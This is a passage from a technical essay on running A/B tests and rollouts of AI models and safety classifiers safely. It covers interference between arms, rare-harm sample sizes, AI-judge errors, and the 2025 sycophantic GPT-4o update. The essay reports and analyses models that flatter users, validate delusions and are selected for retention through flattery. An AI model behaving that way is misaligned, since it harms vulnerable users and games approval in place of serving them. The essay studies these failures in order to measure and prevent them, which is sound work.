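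Dropping the affected users can do more damage. If the system misroutes each request independently with a probability of 0.8%, a user who sends five requests has a 4% chance of being affected, and one who sends 200 has an 80% chance. If the bug affects only one arm, dropping the affected users removes mostly heavy users from that arm, so the two groups are no longer comparable.

Two other bugs overlapped with the misrouting. One corrupted some outputs of Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August and continued to affect Sonnet 4 until 2 September. In a comparison of Opus 4.1 with Sonnet 4 on 30 August, this bug would therefore have affected only the Sonnet 4 arm, even with perfect randomisation.

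### How one arm affects the other

The estimators so far assume that each unit's outcome depends only on its own arm. Statisticians call a violation of this assumption interference, or spillover. In chatbot experiments, it often happens because one user meets both versions. If the developer randomises conversations and sends 5% of them to the new version, a user who has ten conversations has a 40% chance of meeting both versions. If the new version gets 50%, the user is almost certain to meet both. A user whom the new classifier has just blocked may phrase the next request more carefully, and that request may go to the old classifier.

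Memory can carry effects directly from one conversation to another. Suppose a chatbot saves a user's false claim to be a doctor during a conversation screened by the old classifier. If the chatbot relies on that claim in a later conversation under the new classifier, the analyst will attribute any resulting harm to the wrong arm. Effects can also last for the rest of a session, as with the bug in Claude Code, where one idle hour affected every later turn.

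Misusers can retry until they get through, using new conversations or new accounts. Suppose the old classifier lets through 20% of attempts and the new one 10%, and each misuser stops after one success or ten attempts. If the system randomly assigns each attempt to a classifier, the experiment will show that the new classifier halves the success rate per attempt. But 89% of misusers would eventually succeed if everyone had the old classifier, compared with 65% if everyone had the new one. Releasing the new classifier to everyone would therefore reduce the number of successful misusers by only 27%.

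Training one arm on data from the other makes the arms more alike. Cursor trains its Composer model on live users' reactions, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes systems that keep learning as they serve users. Suppose a new classifier has a harm rate of 0.6%, and the jailbreaks it catches are also used to train the old classifier. If this lowers the old classifier's harm rate from 1% to 0.8%, the experiment will show a benefit of 0.2 percentage points, half the 0.4-point benefit over the old classifier before that training.

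### Using the ramp to test for interference

If units don't affect one another, the difference between the arms shouldn't depend on how many other users have the new version. Han, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Interference in A/B Testing with Increasing Allocation*, turn this idea into a permutation test. With users as the units and two stages of a ramp, it works as follows:

1. Take the users who had the new version in both stages and those who had the old version in both. Leave out anyone who switched.
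2. Pair each user of the new version with a user of the old one who has similar characteristics. Random pairs are also valid but usually make the test less powerful.
3. Subtract the old-version user's outcome from the new-version user's to get D_1 for the first stage and D_2 for the second. The test statistic is T = |mean of D_2 − mean of D_1|.
4. For each pair, flip a coin to decide whether to swap D_1 and D_2. Recompute T, and repeat this B times.

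The p-value is

p = (1 + number of repetitions with T at least as large as the observed one) / (B + 1)

A small p-value means that the difference between the arms changed by more than chance would explain. To attribute the change to interference, the test needs two assumptions. Effects must not carry over from one stage to the next, and any change over time must add the same amount to everyone's expected outcome:

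outcome = user's own level in that arm + time effect + independent noise

The time effect then cancels within each pair. Identical classifiers would pass the test even if harm rose from 1% to 3% in both arms. But if one classifier halved harm, the difference between arms would be −0.5 percentage points in the first stage and −1.5 in the second, which could cause a false alarm. A significant result may therefore mean that the effect has changed over time.

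The test can also miss interference. In the example of persistent misusers, the success rate per attempt is 10% in one arm and 20% in the other at every stage of the ramp. Because the difference stays the same, the test can't detect the interference.

The proof assumes that the shares are fixed in advance, but in a gated ramp they depend on earlier results. In the running example, if the two classifiers are identical and the new one passes the gate, its measured harm rate is about 0.11 points too low on average in the first period and correct in the second. Its apparent advantage therefore tends to disappear after the expansion, even without interference. Comparing two stages after the last gate avoids this problem.

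Han and colleagues offer a second test that allows any pattern of change over time. The experimenter chooses a measure of how interference might reach a user, such as the share of the user's friends who have the new version. The test selects users whose own arm never changed, shuffles the arm assignments of everyone else, and checks whether the measure predicts the selected users' outcomes better with the real assignments than with the shuffled ones. A wrong measure lowers the test's power but doesn't cause extra false positives. For an AI product used at work, the measure could be the share of colleagues on the new version. In simulations on a college's Facebook network, the test that assumes a shared time effect had more power than this one.

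LinkedIn uses the simpler test to screen experiments in its advertising marketplace after the 25% stage. One experiment tested a feature that made members easier for advertisers to target. Members with the feature saw more ads than the others at first, but the gap shrank as more members got it, because they were competing for roughly the same advertising budget. Comparing the 10% and 25% stages, the test found strong evidence of interference. AI versions that share limited computing capacity could affect each other similarly, for instance if a slower new model delays the old one's answers.

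LinkedIn uses the p-values to prioritize experiments for a separate platform that divides the marketplace into two halves, one for each version. That platform can run only one experiment at a time. Han and colleagues leave open how to stop a ramp as soon as interference appears, which would require p-values that stay valid when the data are checked repeatedly.

### Randomising users or blocks of time

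Randomising by user keeps each person, along with the chatbot's memory of them, in one arm. The cost is precision, because one user's conversations tend to resemble each other. If every user has m conversations and the outcomes of any two have a correlation of ρ, the variance increases by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten conversations per user and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the variance is multiplied by 1.9, and the standard error rises by 38%. Users who move to the new version as the rollout expands keep the memory stored under the old one. The developer can keep a separate memory for each arm, or compare only users who have never switched.

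A misuser with several accounts can still reach both arms. Randomising by organisation, payment method or device would prevent some of these cases, but would not stop a determined attacker. Randomising larger groups keeps more of the spillover within one arm but leaves fewer independent units.

The developer can also randomise blocks of time, for example by flipping a coin every six hours to choose one version for the whole service. Users then can't reach the other version within a block by opening a second account, and the two versions never compete for capacity. Positivity holds because either version could have been chosen for each block. But two weeks contain only 56 blocks, and drift from block to block adds noise to the comparison. Suppose the harm rate averages 1% and the underlying rate varies between blocks with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. With 200,000 conversations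 and 28 blocks per version, the standard error of the difference is about 0.092 percentage points, twice the 0.045 from randomising individual conversations evenly between the versions.

Even with time blocks, memory can carry over from one block to the next, and a patient attacker can wait for the weaker classifier. Leaving the first hour of each block out of the analysis helps with short-lived effects, such as conversations that span the switch. Everyone gets the new version during its blocks, so the developer loses the protection of a small first stage. It may therefore be better to start with a small random group of users and use time blocks only once the new version seems safe enough for everyone.

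With either kind of randomisation, feedback from one arm can still train the version in the other. The simplest solution is to freeze both versions for the length of the experiment. A developer that wants to compare two systems as they learn can train each only on feedback from its own arm. But with a 5% share, the new version would learn from one-nineteenth as much feedback as the old one, so it might look worse only because it had less data. An even split would remove that disadvantage.

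## Which outcomes can stand for safety

A developer can randomise properly, log every allocation probability and compute a valid interval, yet still release a more harmful model if the analysis measured something other than harm. Statisticians call a measure that stands in for the outcome of interest a proxy, or surrogate. OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o is the best-documented case of a proxy misleading an AI developer.

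### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal in training. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that OpenAI narrowed many candidate models to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety, then gave these to some users in an A/B test. The version that did best was known internally as HH. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily.

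The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH felt off and was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in over-the-top language. OpenAI relied on the positive numbers instead of these impressions. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was flattering users and, more seriously, validating their doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began a full rollback on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours.

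OpenAI later acknowledged that it had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy and that its A/B tests "didn't have the right signals" to show the problem in enough detail. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it had also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Nothing in these accounts suggests a fault in the randomisation. The test measured whether users liked HH and came back to it, and its result was probably correct. But it was a weak check on this update because users' approval had already helped to train the model, so a fault that came from pleasing users too much would look like a success.

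The rollback returned users to GG, a version from March that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also described as too sycophantic. An A/B test between GG and HH could therefore have understated the problem even with a good measure of sycophancy, because it would have shown only how much more sycophantic HH was than GG.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people were hospitalised and three died. The cases show how serious the harm can be, but not how much of it HH caused, because HH was live for only a few days and there is no comparison group. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) noted in July that OpenAI had not arranged independent verification of its fixes. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on subjects including sycophancy and user retention, according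 to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

OpenAI has since begun to measure sycophancy on live traffic. It reported in the GPT-5 system card that, in early A/B tests, the main model's replies were sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o's among free users and 75% less often among paid users. The offline sycophancy score fell by a similar 64%. But OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the same grader supplied both the reward and the measurements, part of the fall could come from the model learning forms of sycophancy that the grader misses.

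### When approval and harm rise together

A proxy is useful if whatever raises it also improves the real outcome. Approval fails this test because an update can raise it while harming users. Suppose two updates each raise the share of thumbs-up ratings from 60% to 63%, one by correcting factual errors and the other by agreeing with users who are wrong. Both get the same A/B result, although the first helps users and the second harms them. Even a long record of past tests in which approval and safety improved together would not justify using approval as a proxy if all those updates worked by correcting errors.

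Evidence from real use suggests that user ratings and safety can conflict. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to look for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs or take over their value judgments or personal decisions. Among conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for this had above-average thumbs-up rates. This correlation may not be causal, because people who want validation may both steer a conversation that way and rate it highly. The experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) provide stronger causal evidence. Participants rated a sycophantic model higher than a non-sycophantic one on quality and trust, and said they were more likely to use it again. The sycophantic model also made them less willing to repair a conflict with another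 person.

A bad proxy for safety leads to more harm when allocation is adaptive. Suppose a flattering model gets a thumbs-up in 63% of conversations and a franker one in 60%, while severe harm occurs in 0.08% and 0.04% of conversations, respectively. If a million conversations were split evenly, about 600 would involve severe harm. By the large-sample formula given earlier, Thompson sampling on the ratings would send all but about 7,000 conversations to the flattering model, and about 800 would involve severe harm.

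The rule also collects too little data on the franker model to detect the difference in harm reliably. The franker model would have only about three harmful conversations, compared with nearly 800 for the flattering model. The true difference in harm would be less than two standard errors, compared with about eight under the even split. A rule that used each user's characteristics could send the flattering model specifically to the people who respond most strongly to flattery. OpenAI has not described any such rule in the GPT-4o test, so this is a risk of combining adaptive allocation with approval ratings, not an explanation of what happened there.

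### Selection for retention

A company that runs many A/B tests and keeps the versions that bring users back is selecting for retention, whatever its engineers intend. Some of the gain in retention will come from more useful models. But a model can also keep users by flattering them, ending each answer with another question, hiding gaps in its knowledge that might send them to a competitor, or encouraging emotional attachment.

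A simple model shows how quickly this could add up. Suppose each candidate changes the daily return rate through both usefulness and flattery. Both changes are random and average zero, each with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Picking the best of five candidates raises the return rate by about 0.8 points on average, half of it from flattery. After eight rounds, flattery has added 3.3 points to the return rate, although nobody aimed for it. If candidates vary twice as much in flattery as in usefulness, four-fifths of each round's gain comes from flattery.

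Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that return rates had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025, and that an internal memo that October set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI's defence is that people return because ChatGPT is useful. That is surely true of many users, but the return rate can't distinguish them from people who return for other reasons.

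Selection through A/B tests probably contributes less to sycophancy than training does, because a choice among five candidates contains very little information compared with the data used to train them. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in several model families. It found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, generally added the most, though some forms were already common before that stage. A/B tests may therefore matter more because they fail to screen out sycophancy than because they cause it.

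One reply is to set limits on harm metrics instead of adding them to the goal. The developer then picks the version users like best among those that meet the limits, so approval can't make up for harm beyond those limits. After the GPT-4o rollback, OpenAI made a similar commitment to block launches over proxy measurements or qualitative concerns, even when A/B tests look good. Under that policy, the doubts about HH could have stopped the release.

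A limit of "no significant increase in harm" is easy to satisfy with a small test. With 10,000 conversations per arm and a harm rate of 0.05%, a version that doubles the rate would pass about three times in four. A stricter rule requires the upper end of the confidence interval for the increase to be below a stated tolerance, so a lack of data counts against release. The developer should also compare each version with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor, because harm can double in eight releases if each is allowed to be 10% more harmful than the last.

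Testing more candidates against the same limit also makes it more likely that a harmful one will pass by luck. If each of ten harmful candidates has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

### How much data a rare harm needs

Limits work only if the experiment can measure the harm. For harm rates p_0 (old) and p_1 (new), a two-sided test at the 5% level has 80% power if each arm has about

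n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_0(1 − p_0) + p_1(1 − p_1)] / (p_0 − p_1)²

units. To detect a fall from 0.05% to 0.04%, this gives about 706,000 per arm, or 1.4 million in total. If the new version gets a fixed share g of the traffic, the total is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p_0(1 − p_0)/(1 − g) + p_1(1 − p_1)/g] / (p_0 − p_1)²

With g at 5%, N is about 6.7 million. The requirement depends strongly on the size of the change:

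| Harm rate, old to new | Total units, even split | Total units, 5% on the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 1% to 0.8% | 70,000 | 332,000 |
| 0.05% to 0.025% | 188,000 | 694,000 |
| 0.05% to 0.04% | 1.4 million | 6.7 million |
| 0.05% to 0.045% | 6.0 million | 30 million |

Rates this low are realistic. In 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting the user's view of reality in 0.076%. In 0.048%, the user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief or acted on one. A sample of that size, split evenly between two versions, would be just large enough to detect a one-fifth reduction in the 0.048% rate. If the developer randomised users instead of conversations, and each user's conversations resembled one another, the experiment would need more data. With the variance factor of 1.9 from the earlier example, it would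 need about 2.8 million conversations.

Showing that a new version is no worse takes about as much data as showing that it is better. If both versions have a harm rate of 0.05%, the developer needs about 785,000 units per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of 0.01 percentage points.

Developers can reduce these sample sizes by measuring a more common event that can lead to harm. About 1,800 replies per arm would be enough to detect a rise in sycophantic replies from 10% to 13%, so the rarity of severe harm doesn't explain why the GPT-4o test missed sycophancy. A sycophantic reply is a much closer proxy for harm to the user than a thumbs-up, but developers still need evidence about how often such replies lead to harm.

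Another option is to estimate harm before release. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the candidate model writes new replies in past conversations, so no users see them. The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, which is too large an error to detect a 20% fall in harm. Williams and colleagues report that the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

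### When there are only a few cases

The sample-size formula assumes that the estimated difference is approximately normal, which is reasonable with hundreds of harmful cases per arm. The first stage of a rollout may have almost none. If the new version handles 4,000 conversations and has a harm rate of 0.05%, we expect two harmful ones. There is a 13.5% chance of seeing none, in which case the usual interval is zero plus or minus zero. In this example, a nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 86% of the time. Almost all of the misses put the harm rate too low, which favours releasing the new version.

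An exact calculation avoids this. If n conversations produce no harm, the 95% upper limit on the harm rate is about 3/n, because a higher rate would produce at least one case of harm more than 95% of the time. For 4,000 conversations the limit is 0.075%, so a first stage with no observed harm can't rule out a harm rate above the old version's 0.05%.

An exact binomial test can also compare two arms. If the versions are equally harmful, each harmful conversation comes from the new arm with probability g, as in the bets described earlier. Suppose g is 5% and three of the first 20 harmful conversations come from the new arm, when the expected number is one. The exact probability of three or more is 7.5%. The normal approximation gives a one-sided p-value of 2%, which overstates the evidence that the new version is worse. In a gated ramp, the analyst can apply the exact test within each period,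 since g is fixed before the period starts.

Small counts can also distort the allocation. Under Neyman allocation, an arm with no harmful cases so far has an estimated standard deviation of zero, so the rule would stop sending it traffic when its harm rate is least certain. One remedy is to add half a case to the count and one to the sample size, as Williams and colleagues do when comparing rates. Zero cases in 4,000 then become an estimated rate of 0.0125%. Guaranteeing each arm a minimum share of traffic gives more direct protection.

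### Harm labels from an AI judge

People can't read a million conversations, so another model usually labels the harmful ones. Its errors matter more when harm is rare. Suppose this judge catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. If the true harm rate is 0.05%, the judge flags 0.145% of conversations, and more than two-thirds of those flags are false. If the true rate fell to 0.04%, the flag rate would fall by only 0.009 percentage points, and noise from the false flags would make that change much harder to detect. The developer would need 2.7 million conversations per arm, compared with 706,000 if the labels had no errors.

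Larger samples can't fix a judge's errors when the error rates differ between the arms. Suppose two versions are equally harmful, but the new one writes more cautiously, and the judge wrongly flags 0.09% of its harmless conversations, compared with 0.1% of the old version's. The new version then appears to reduce harm by 0.01 percentage points, the size of effect the experiment was meant to detect. Randomisation doesn't help, because the new version causes the difference in errors.

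Published figures for a judge's agreement with people are often too coarse to rule this out. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of their judge's ratings were within one level of the human rating on a four-level severity scale. By that measure, a conversation that people call moderate and the judge calls severe counts as agreement. For GPT-5, OpenAI found 75% agreement between people and its grader for factual claims. Its researchers examined the disagreements and thought the grader tended to find more errors than people did, so human labels aren't a perfect standard either.

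Judges can also be inconsistent. *From weeks to a day*, an Airbnb engineering article by Saberidokht, reports that the same judge's scores drift by about 1% between runs on the same data, while real improvements are often only 1–3%. Airbnb stores each score and reuses it when the same output appears again. This makes comparisons repeatable, but it also preserves any mistake in the score. Saberidokht advises distrusting a difference that disappears when another judge does the scoring. In a ramp, the developer should also label both periods with the same version of the judge. Otherwise, a stricter judge in the second period would make the new version look worse, just as a new jailbreak would.

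A random sample of human labels can correct the judge. Let J_i be the judge's label for conversation i and H_i the human label, each 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. Let r_i be the known chance that a person reviews the conversation, and let R_i be 1 if someone does. The corrected outcome is

J_i + R_i × (H_i − J_i) / r_i

This has the same form as AIPW, with the judge supplying the prediction. Its average equals the average human label no matter how inaccurate the judge is, as long as every conversation has some chance of human review. The analyst can use it in place of Y_i in the weighted estimators described earlier.

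The choice of conversations to review largely determines whether the correction is useful. Take 700,000 conversations in one arm, of which 350 are harmful. The judge described above catches 315 of these, misses 35 and wrongly flags about 700 others. Suppose that 30 of the missed cases are among the 7,000 conversations that scored just below its threshold:

| Conversations that people review | Number reviewed | Standard deviation added to the estimated number of harmful cases |
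|---|---|---|
| A random 1% of all | 7,000 | 270 |
| All flagged, and 1% of the rest | 8,000 | 59 |
| All flagged, all just below the threshold, and 1% of the rest | 15,000 | 22 |

A fall from 0.05% to 0.04% would mean 70 fewer harmful cases. The noise from the second plan is nearly that large, and only the last plan keeps it well below 70. Reviewers should not know which version they are reading. Privacy rules may limit review to users who have agreed to it, in which case the correction applies only to people like them.

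### Harm that appears after the traffic has moved

Some harms take longer to appear than a ramp takes to finish. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe users whose delusions lasted for weeks or months. Sharma and colleagues found that most patterns of reality distortion escalated over the course of a conversation. MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes research suggesting that the model can also change as it adapts to a user over time. A test that lasts a few days could miss all of this. Thumbs-up ratings arrive within seconds, so the experiment can use them to shift traffic before these harms appear.

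The delay can also make a new version look safer than it is. Suppose 0.05% of conversations with either the old or the new version lead to harm that becomes visible two weeks later. Total traffic is the same every week, and the new version gets 5% of it for two weeks and 50% in the third. At the end of the third week, only harm from the first week's conversations is visible. If the analyst divides the number of visible harms by all of each version's conversations so far, the harm rate is 0.004% for the new version and 0.020% for the old one. The new version looks almost five times safer because a larger share of its conversations are too recent for harm to have shown. A bandit that counts "no harm yet" as "no harm" would make the same mistake and send the new version more traffic.

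The analyst can avoid this by giving every conversation the same follow-up time and leaving out those that haven't reached it. Here that means using only the first week of follow-up, when both rates are 0.05%. The weights should use the allocation probability at the time the conversation was assigned, not at the time the harm was discovered.

Measuring slow harms also requires keeping some users on the old version. OpenAI released HH to everyone within two days, which would have left no randomised comparison for harm that took a month to develop. A developer can keep a random 5% of users on the old version after the main release and compare the two groups for as long as the harm might take to appear. With this split, detecting a fall from 0.05% to 0.04% of users harmed would take about 8.2 million users in total. This would have been feasible for OpenAI, since ChatGPT had 500 million weekly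 users at the time of the GPT-4o update, but few other developers have that many users.
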